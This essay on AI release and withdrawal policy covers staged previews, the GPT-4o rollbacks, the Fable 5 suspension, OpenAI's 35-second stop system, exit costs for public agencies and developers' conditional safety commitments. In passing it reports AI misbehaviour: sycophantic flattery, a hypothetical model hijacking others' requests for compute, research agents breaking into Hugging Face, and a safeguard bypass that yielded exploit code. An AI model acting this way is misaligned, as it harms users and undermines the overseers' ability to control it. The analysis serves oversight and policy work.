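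Leaving the decision to developers also has dangers. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, points out that drug companies don't approve their own medicines and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft. Governments may also know about threats that a company doesn't. These are good reasons for officials to set the test and check the results, but they don't mean officials must approve a customer list.

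### Are the stages only marketing?

A restricted release is good publicity because it suggests that a model is too powerful for ordinary people. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking this kind of publicity when it restricted GPT-2 in 2019. The commercial motive is larger now. By the time of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings at valuations approaching $1 trillion.

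A stage can be good publicity and still make a release safer, but it is more convincing as a safety measure if the developer would have been willing to stop. When OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview, it already expected a wider release within weeks, so the preview was a real check only if the company was willing to delay that release. Its September pause is better evidence that it will sometimes accept a delay, though that pause followed a failure during training and was unrelated to a public rollout.

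Some stages add little even when the developer is sincere. If a new model is only slightly more capable than existing ones and the developer has tested it well, another two weeks of preview with 20 partners is unlikely to change anything. The case for a preview is stronger after a large jump in capability or when the developer doubts its own tests.

A developer could answer the charge of marketing by publishing its pass criteria before each stage and the results afterwards, including those of any model that failed. Before each release, it could also publish forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues. Outsiders could then compare the forecasts with what happened and see any errors, including ones as large as the error for calculator hacking.

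## Withdrawing a model after release

Even a careful rollout will miss some faults, so a developer also needs a way to withdraw a model. How well it can do this depends on three periods. Detection time runs from when a fault starts causing harm until somebody recognises it. Stopping time runs from that recognition until the harm stops, including any time spent deciding what to do. Restoration time runs from the stop until users have a reliable service again.

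Suppose the benefits agency's software decides 400 claims each working day and wrongly refuses four of them. If staff take 30 working days to notice and two more to switch the software off, it will wrongly refuse 128 people. An instant off switch would spare eight of them, but noticing in half the time would spare 60. Once the software is off, if caseworkers can decide only 150 claims a day by hand, the backlog grows by 250 a day until the service returns.

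Some damage remains however quickly the developer withdraws a model. A tenant who wins an appeal can get her housing benefit back, but not the flat she lost while waiting. An attacker who used a model to find a weakness in a hospital's software still knows about it after the model is gone. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a user who gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen and circulates the design. The developer can close his account and stop others from doing the same, but can't recall the design. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, it can't recall the model either.

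### From mild corrections to a shutdown

O'Brien and his co-authors adapted their scheme from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for incidents before they happen. They list five kinds of correction. A developer can limit who uses a model, how often they use it, which features they can use, and what they use it for, or can shut the model down. They call these a toolbox because a developer can combine them. They suggest using mild corrections on weak evidence and requiring much stronger evidence for a shutdown.

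| Correction | Example | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a function | Block code that looks like malware | One ability |
| Limit users | Keep only emergency services and others approved in advance | Nothing for those users, everything for the rest |
| Return to an older version | Replace the newest model with its predecessor | The newest abilities |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market | The whole service |

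The order depends on who is affected. A company cut off by a limit on users would have preferred the older version. In the pathogen example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining the two measures, so that users whose work is critical to safety keep the model and everyone else gets the previous one until the developer fixes the fault.

An older version of a withdrawn model may have the same fault. In one hypothetical case, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts it down and does not bring back any earlier model until it has tested all of them for the same behaviour.

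A developer can only use a correction that it has prepared. It needs working filters, a list of approved users, an older model ready to run and a rule about who may act. In the invented case, the head of the night team orders the shutdown while the chief executive is asleep. Toyota similarly lets any factory worker stop the production line by pulling a cord. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that these corrections depend on preset thresholds and continuous monitoring. These corrections were a proposal illustrated with imaginary incidents, but developers have since withdrawn several real models.

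### Two reversals of GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which helped. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had taken about two days to detect the problem and up to two more to stop it. Users had no gap in service because the older version directly replaced the update.

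OpenAI had a chance to catch the fault earlier. Some of its testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked fine and users in small trials liked the new version. The company trusted the trials, which were a poor guide because people tend to like flattery.

In the second reversal, OpenAI restored a model it had withdrawn. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmer manner or regarded it as a friend. The next day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within a week they could choose it again. OpenAI could do this quickly because it had kept running the model for outside developers. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice.

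A protest shows how much people depend on a model, not whether the developer should have withdrawn it. Users who had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to object, and they may also have been the most at risk from its tendency to flatter.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

OpenAI made the decision itself in both of those cases, but in June 2026 the US government made it for Anthropic, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented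 and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

Anthropic was ordered to limit who could use the models, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody that day. Few developers had a reason to build such checks, because export controls on AI had mostly concerned chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, now advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need them.

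| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected security partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Government approves its return to some US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Selected organisations |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Stopping the models had taken hours, but restoring Fable 5 took 19 days, 12 of them working days. If the benefits agency had relied on Fable 5 with no replacement, its backlog would have grown by 3,000 claims.

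The model that returned was also harder to use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the reported misuse in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests, which then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and had to pay extra for it after that. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports a testing group's claim that the model's score for fixing faulty code fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has verified that figure, but it points to a problem in measuring restoration time, since a service can be back online and still not do what customers bought it for.

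### Whether the danger justified it

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to find several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce that code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it says government researchers also found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

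The government's best defence is that it couldn't have known this on 12 June. A bypass that reveals one minor weakness might be the first sign of a much more general one. Few customers can have rebuilt their work around the model three days after release, so suspending it then was less disruptive than it would have been a year later. But the eventual fix was a filter on one function, the mildest correction in the table. The government could have asked for that first and kept a shutdown in reserve.

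The burden of this caution fell on customers, who lost a product without warning over a fault that few of them had anything to do with. The government that made the decision had no contract with them. People who aren't harmed by a false alarm are likely to act on weaker evidence than they should. Developers have the opposite bias, because a withdrawal reduces their sales while much of the harm from leaving a faulty model in place falls on other people.

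A written standard, agreed before the next incident, could limit both biases. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first question. The companies drafting the standard would also be subject to it, so a government would have good reason to set the thresholds itself. Anthropic says it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process.

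### Stopping a computation within 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a much faster way to stop its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. After an order to stop, Control Room refuses the job's requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused by default.

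This design doesn't depend on the job responding to a stop command. The job's code may keep running, but the job can get nothing more from the model. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of how often it has used the system.

The September training run that reached an outside chatbot kept going for hours after the alert because it failed to stop automatically and staff were then unsure whether it should have stopped, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Control Room should make automatic stops more dependable, but OpenAI also needs a rule for what happens to a run while staff decide.

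OpenAI seems to have adopted a rule that stops a run when doubts about it remain unresolved. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that time. The monitoring takes about 20% extra computing, which is a lot for a company short of computing power.

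Switching off a product is technically no harder than stopping an experiment. OpenAI runs its public models on more centralised systems, which it could already take down, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours. But stopping a product can halt a customer's business, not just delay some researchers. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, before other companies depended on them. They worry that developers will become more reluctant to withdraw models as dependence grows, and in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. Customers can reduce that danger through their own contracts and fallback plans.

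Restoring what was withdrawn can be slow even when no customers are involved. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way for research models to run code, but then had to check each kind of work separately, and some needed changes before it could resume. Clinical trials can also be harder to resume than to pause. AstraZeneca could pause a trial of its Covid vaccine when a participant fell ill, but needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue it.

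### Models that nobody can withdraw

All these corrections require the developer to control access, and O'Brien and colleagues say they are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the model. The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make people install it, and users can remove any safeguards the original had. Websites can delete their copies, but those on private computers remain. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it only while the weights stay secret, so a theft or leak would have the same effect as publication.

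Yet one of the main benefits of an open model is also that nobody can withdraw it. A British agency using Fable 5 for housing benefit claims in June would have lost access because of a foreign government's unrelated worries about cybersecurity. If it had downloaded the weights of an open model instead, it could have carried on. It could also keep applicants' medical records on its own computers, adapt the model to its own forms, and keep using a version it had tested even after the developer moved to a new one. Outside researchers can study an open model in ways its developer might not allow on its own servers, and may find faults the developer missed.

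Downloaded weights can make a commitment easier for the agency to reverse, because it can change its hosting company without changing its model, but the release is permanent for everyone else. How much that matters depends on what the model adds to those already available. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce the Amazon findings included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Withholding another model of similar ability would do little to stop attackers, while publishing the first model able to design a new pathogen could do harm that no later correction would undo.

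A developer can keep some of both benefits by running a model on its own servers first and publishing the weights once wide use has exposed the common faults. The delay disadvantages researchers and small companies, and the hosted period won't reveal what people can do after removing the safeguards, which the developer has to test separately. The developer should also demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before an ordinary launch, because it can't recall them afterward. The planner in Gans's model should likewise be more cautious when she can't undo adoption.

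## Adopting AI so that an organisation can change course

A customer may need to stop using an AI system even if its developer has no plans to withdraw it. After two or three years with claims software, the benefits agency would have adapted its records, offices and staff to it, and the right to cancel the contract would not reverse those changes.

### What makes leaving expensive

The agency can keep its exit cost down, but each measure has its own cost. The figures below are illustrative, for an agency that handles 400 claims a working day and pays the supplier £5 million a year.

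| What ties the agency in | What keeps the exit open | Price a year | Time to leave without it | Time to leave with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract length | One-year term with options to renew and three months' notice | £400,000 | Up to 5 years | 3 months |
| Data formats | A monthly export that another supplier has managed to load | £50,000 | 6 months | 1 month |
| No alternative supplier | A second supplier that handles a tenth of the claims | £300,000 | 18 months | 2 weeks |
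| Dismissed staff and lost skill | Five more caseworkers than the software requires, who all decide some claims unaided | £250,000 | 9 months | None for urgent claims |
| Redesigned work | A written manual procedure that each office rehearses twice a year | £50,000 | 3 months | 1 day |

The agency can leave only as fast as the slowest of these allows. If it buys only the short contract, it can give three months' notice but still needs 18 months to find another supplier. The £400,000 would then buy very little, even as a bargaining tool, because the supplier would know that the agency couldn't leave. It makes more sense to start with whatever takes longest.

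The contract should fix renewal prices at the start, or the supplier can raise them once the agency depends on the software. The export should include caseworkers' corrections to past drafts, since a new supplier could learn more from those than from the claims alone. A second supplier's product may run on the same model as the first's, in which case both products would stop working if the developer withdrew that model.

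Keeping caseworkers is the most expensive measure if the agency keeps all of them. Suppose it receives 400 claims a day, and a caseworker can decide five a day by hand or check eight drafts. The agency needs 80 caseworkers without software, 50 if they check every draft, and 25 if the software settles half the claims alone. At £50,000 each, keeping all 80 in that last case would cost £2.75 million a year more than keeping 25 and cancel the saving. Keeping 30 would cost only £250,000 more, and they could decide 150 claims a day if the software stopped. That would be enough to handle claims from people about to lose their homes, provided the agency had worked out beforehand how to find those claims in the queue.

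### Two companies that reversed

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer-service staff that it no longer needed their jobs, because an AI voice bot was taking calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided the jobs were redundant. It let the staff choose whether to stay, move to other work or leave.

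This reversal was easy because it took only weeks and the 45 people involved could still be asked to stay. If the bank had shrunk its call centre over two years by not replacing people who left, it would have needed a long recruitment drive to rebuild the team. The bank could also have told within days, from queue lengths and overtime, whether the remaining staff could cope.

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, which Klarna said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He said Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person.

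Klarna kept the assistant, though. By November 2025 the company said it was doing the work of 853 human agents. Klarna had also added a human service alongside the AI, at a fraction of that service's former size. All these figures are Klarna's own, and for most of the period it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to make the technology sound impressive. Two well-publicised cases also don't show how often companies regret such cuts, since companies that regret them quietly don't make the news.

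### Whether people keep the skill

A retained caseworker is a useful fallback only if she can still decide a claim without an AI draft. The best-known evidence on this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After that, the centres did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

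| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. Researchers had worried about this effect for years, and it seemed to appear within three months.

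But the study was observational, and something other than skill may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, yet the last row of the table shows that these doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it arrived. That suggests a difference in workload or patients that affected colonoscopies both with and without AI. Even if the doctors did get worse, they may have become less attentive on days without AI rather than less skilled, which would be easier to reverse.

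The study gives the agency good reason to measure its caseworkers' skill, but it is not a reliable guide to how much that skill will decline. If caseworkers decide one claim in ten without seeing the software's draft, the agency learns how accurate the software is and whether the caseworkers are losing skill.

### What the UK and US governments require

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 recommended a "Scan, Pilot, Scale" approach, in which departments look for promising uses of AI, try them quickly on a small scale, and spread the ones that work. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* adopted this as policy, but departments can skip a step without breaking any rule. Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, examines the approach from a procurement perspective and quotes the plan's warning that becoming a good customer will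 take "radical change, especially in procurement".

The United States has more detailed rules, in two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how federal agencies use AI. It sets minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. AI used to decide benefit claims counts as high-impact unless an official documents why it doesn't. Agencies had a year to comply and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the safeguards.

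The memo exempts pilots from its safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. The agency should let people opt out where possible and still apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length, so an agency that finds the safeguards burdensome has a reason to keep calling its system a pilot. A wrongful refusal harms a tenant just as much in a pilot, so the right of appeal is a bad safeguard to leave out.

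The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers buying. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them after that date. Where applicable, contracts must include:

- protection against lock-in, such as portable data and models, transfer of knowledge, rights to code produced under the contract and clear pricing
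- a permanent ban on training commercial AI with the agency's non-public data unless the agency consents
- the agency's right to test the system regularly, with data that the supplier can't see if the agency runs the test itself

The memo also encourages, but does not require, agencies to make suppliers return to an earlier version if a new one falls short, to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, and to start arranging the transfer of data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract.

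M-25-21 was still in use in late August 2026, when the federal personnel office applied it to hiring. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that, under the office's reading of "principal basis", a use generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the records behind an AI summary before deciding, but is high-impact if she approves the output without reviewing them. By the same reading, the claims software would become high-impact if caseworkers stopped reading the files, even if the software and the contract stayed the same. A manager wouldn't see this from her desk, but she could find out by planting errors in a few drafts each week and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

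### Do pilots end or grow because of evidence?

US agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. Where the stage was known, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet started, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired roughly 9%. These totals don't show why any particular system stopped or grew. Some agencies don't give each system a lasting identification number, so an outsider can't follow a pilot from one year to the next.

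The safeguards are also hard to check. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information on risk management for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use. That doesn't prove the safeguards were missing, since an agency may test a system without reporting it. FedScoop reported that when the deadline to comply or stop arrived in April 2026, several agencies changed their entries, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. A few of the relabelled systems may never have deserved the label, but removing it takes much less work than complying, and the narrow wording makes it easy.

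GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, examined 13 AI purchases in four agencies, too few to represent the whole government. None of the agencies were systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, because their policies didn't require it. M-25-22 had ordered a shared collection of useful contract terms and prices, but officials at these agencies said they weren't ready to contribute. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to change their policies.

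British evidence points the same way. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), quoted in the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, found no systematic way of pooling what departments had learned from pilots, and few examples of successful use at scale. The department responsible has since moved most of its deadlines for acting on the committee's report from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that moving beyond pilots was slow and used a lot of resources, partly because teams struggled to show early on that a project was worth the money.

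Both governments therefore have a policy of learning from pilots, but there is little evidence that they learn from them. An agency that wants its own pilot to settle a question has to write down beforehand what result would settle it.

### A one-page commitment

The benefits agency could do this on a single page, again with illustrative figures:

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Decided now | From 1 February 2027, the software drafts decisions on one claim in five for a year, in two offices. A caseworker signs each decision, and nobody loses a post because of the pilot |
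| Deferred | Whether to expand, cut posts, sign for longer than a year or let the software settle simple claims alone |
| Gate for expansion | On 2,000 claims decided twice, the software wrongly refuses at most 10 more people than caseworkers do. Caseworkers catch nine in ten planted errors. Both offices have worked for a day without the software |
| Review date | 1 November 2027. The director of operations decides and publishes her reasons |
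| If nobody decides | The contract ends on 31 January 2028 and caseworkers take the claims back |
| Maximum exit cost | £600,000: £200,000 for the supplier, £150,000 to convert data and £250,000 for overtime |

For the first test, caseworkers decide 2,000 of the pilot's 20,000 claims without seeing the software's draft. Where they and the software disagree, senior staff judge which decision was right without knowing which came from the software. At five claims a day, the caseworkers' decisions take 400 days of their time, which costs about £90,000.

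The margin of 10 allows for chance. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 1% of applicants, that is about 20 people in 2,000. If the gate required the software to do no worse, equally accurate software would fail almost half the time through bad luck. With a margin of 10, it fails about 5% of the time. Software that makes twice as many wrongful refusals still passes about 11% of the time, if its errors are independent of the caseworkers'. The agency can reduce both risks by deciding more claims twice, at about £45 per extra claim.

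The exit cost needs regular checking against its limit, because it can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. An office may start keeping its standard letters in the supplier's system, or stop teaching new recruits the manual procedure because they never seem to need it. The head of finance should recalculate the exit cost every quarter. If it passes £600,000, the pilot shouldn't expand until somebody has brought it down or the director has openly accepted a higher limit.

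The page also protects caseworkers' posts during the pilot, so the agency saves almost nothing in its first year. But if it budgeted for the savings from the start, as the five-year contract encourages, it would spend them before it knew whether they existed. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for the committees that oversee public bodies' risks, cautions against a similar mistake. According to Digital Watch's summary, *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*, the committees shouldn't assume that productivity gains will become savings across the organisation. A caseworker who saves ten minutes on every claim doesn't reduce the wage bill unless the agency gives her more claims or employs fewer people.

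### Pilots that never end

The strongest objection to this caution is that the large gains come from redesigning work, which a cautious pilot doesn't do. Xavier draws on research by Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, who argue that governments benefit from AI only when they also change their routines, structures and culture. The agency's own figures support their argument. Having caseworkers check every draft reduces the number it needs from 80 to 50, but letting the software settle half the claims reduces it to 25. A pilot in which somebody signs every decision can't produce the second saving.

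A survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August 2026 is also consistent with the objection but does not confirm it. More large companies were scaling AI agents than a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profit stayed flat. Companies may be adding agents to old ways of working, but other explanations fit just as well. The two findings may not describe the same companies, and those that began this year may not have had time to profit. The share reporting an effect also ignores the size of that effect, so it could stay flat while the gains grew. The answers are managers' own estimates, collected by a firm that sells advice on redesigning work.

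Even without the survey, the objection is right about pilots that have already produced the evidence they were set up to gather. Once the software has passed the gate, and tests on simple claims have shown that it can settle them alone, every further year in which staff sign everything costs the agency 25 posts, or £1.25 million. All five measures in the first table together cost less, at £1.05 million a year. Brookings points out another danger, that much more capable systems may replace the one on trial before an agency can expand it, and notes that US agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins.

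The agency can avoid most of this by testing the redesign in one office. After November 2027, that office could let the software settle simple claims from start to finish, with fewer caseworkers on the hard ones, while the other offices carried on as before. The test would show whether the larger saving is real. If it went badly, the agency would have only one office to repair and experienced people nearby to help.

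Some redesigns can't be tried in one office. If the law requires a single application form for the whole country, the agency can't pick one town and replace the form with a conversation there. It would have to switch everywhere at once, and so would all the charities that help people apply. The agency would have to judge such a change from tests on old claims and from other countries' experience, and accept that reversing it would cost far more than £600,000.

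## Promises that bind only if a threshold is crossed

AI developers also face decisions that they can't test on a small scale. No safe trial would show how many people a model could help to build a biological weapon, and experts disagree about whether any model will soon be able to help at all. A developer can prepare without settling that disagreement by making a conditional, or if-then, commitment, which is a promise to take a stated action if a model gains that ability.

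Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it for policymakers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could guide an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model gave this person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%, the developer could release it only with protections that a determined user couldn't get around. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both would neither release nor keep the model.

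People who disagree about when the ability will appear can accept the same promise. Those who expect it next year think the promise will soon force companies to protect their models, while those who think it will never appear expect the promise to require little more than testing.

### The parts of the promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 developers. Its counts show which parts of a conditional commitment companies are willing to write down.

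| Part | What it settles | Policies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which ability calls for a response | 9 |
| Test | How to find out whether a model has it | 7 aim to draw out the model's full ability, and 9 say when or how often to test |
| Required safeguard | What must be in place | 12 cover misuse after release, and 11 cover theft of the model |
| Halt condition | When to stop if the safeguard isn't ready | 9 for release, 8 for development |
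| Power to revise | How the developer may change the policy | 12 |

Six of the 12 developers had every part in their policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. All 12 kept the power to revise their policies, and four didn't say when they would halt development.

Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold is probably the hardest part to get right. Developers can't give volunteers the equipment to make a real weapon, so most ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may still be of no use to a terrorist. Karnofsky therefore suggests requiring safeguards once tests show that the ability is near, much as a planner sets a trigger below the danger level.

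He also warns that the method suits sudden disasters better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, which may be too hard to anticipate. The benefits agency's wrongful refusals cause harm that builds up this way, though the agency can at least count them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped protections into levels and required stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described a public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models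 without adequate safeguards.

The promise seems to have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of protection, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it developed the filters to comply with the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but METR's counts confirm that the idea spread.

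Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause whatever rivals did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against biological weapons. But its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as models that could double the pace of AI progress, and they depend on what rivals are doing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, puts them this way:

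| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
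| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. It also said that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

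Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections were more than one company could provide alone. For example, researchers at RAND consider security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and think achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is plausible, but Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, and it gave up the promise before it had ever had to pause under it.

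According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The person who led the policy's rewrite replied to this kind of criticism in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also accepts that people could easily have got the impression of an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled employees saying only that the company might revise the policy as it learned more, which is a very different reason from a lack of similar commitments by rivals.

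Anthropic was entitled to change the policy, but the change was larger than a warning about rivals would suggest. In 2024 Karnofsky had recommended an escape clause that would release a company from its promise to pause if a rival that had made no such promise came close to building a more capable model. A company that knew little about its rivals would still have to pause under that clause, whereas the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay unless it has clear evidence about them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide, so the promise will seldom bind.

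Anthropic also amended the threshold in July, specifying that a model doesn't cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady trend might continue rather than accelerate. The amendment became important in November, when Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. But the amendment may not help Anthropic much, since METR estimated in October that the overall pace of development inside the company had roughly doubled.

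Anthropic has replaced some hard commitments with published goals, and it grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. That is real progress, but a company that chooses its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet.

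Anthropic then slowed down although no promise required it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay proactive and not a response to a particular danger. He announced it 11 days after the company's stock-market debut, when investors had strong reasons to want new products. This is good evidence that Anthropic will voluntarily accept some delay, but not that it would accept a long one with a rival ahead.

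### What OpenAI's framework required in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

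Under OpenAI's rules, as quoted by METR, a High model needs security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

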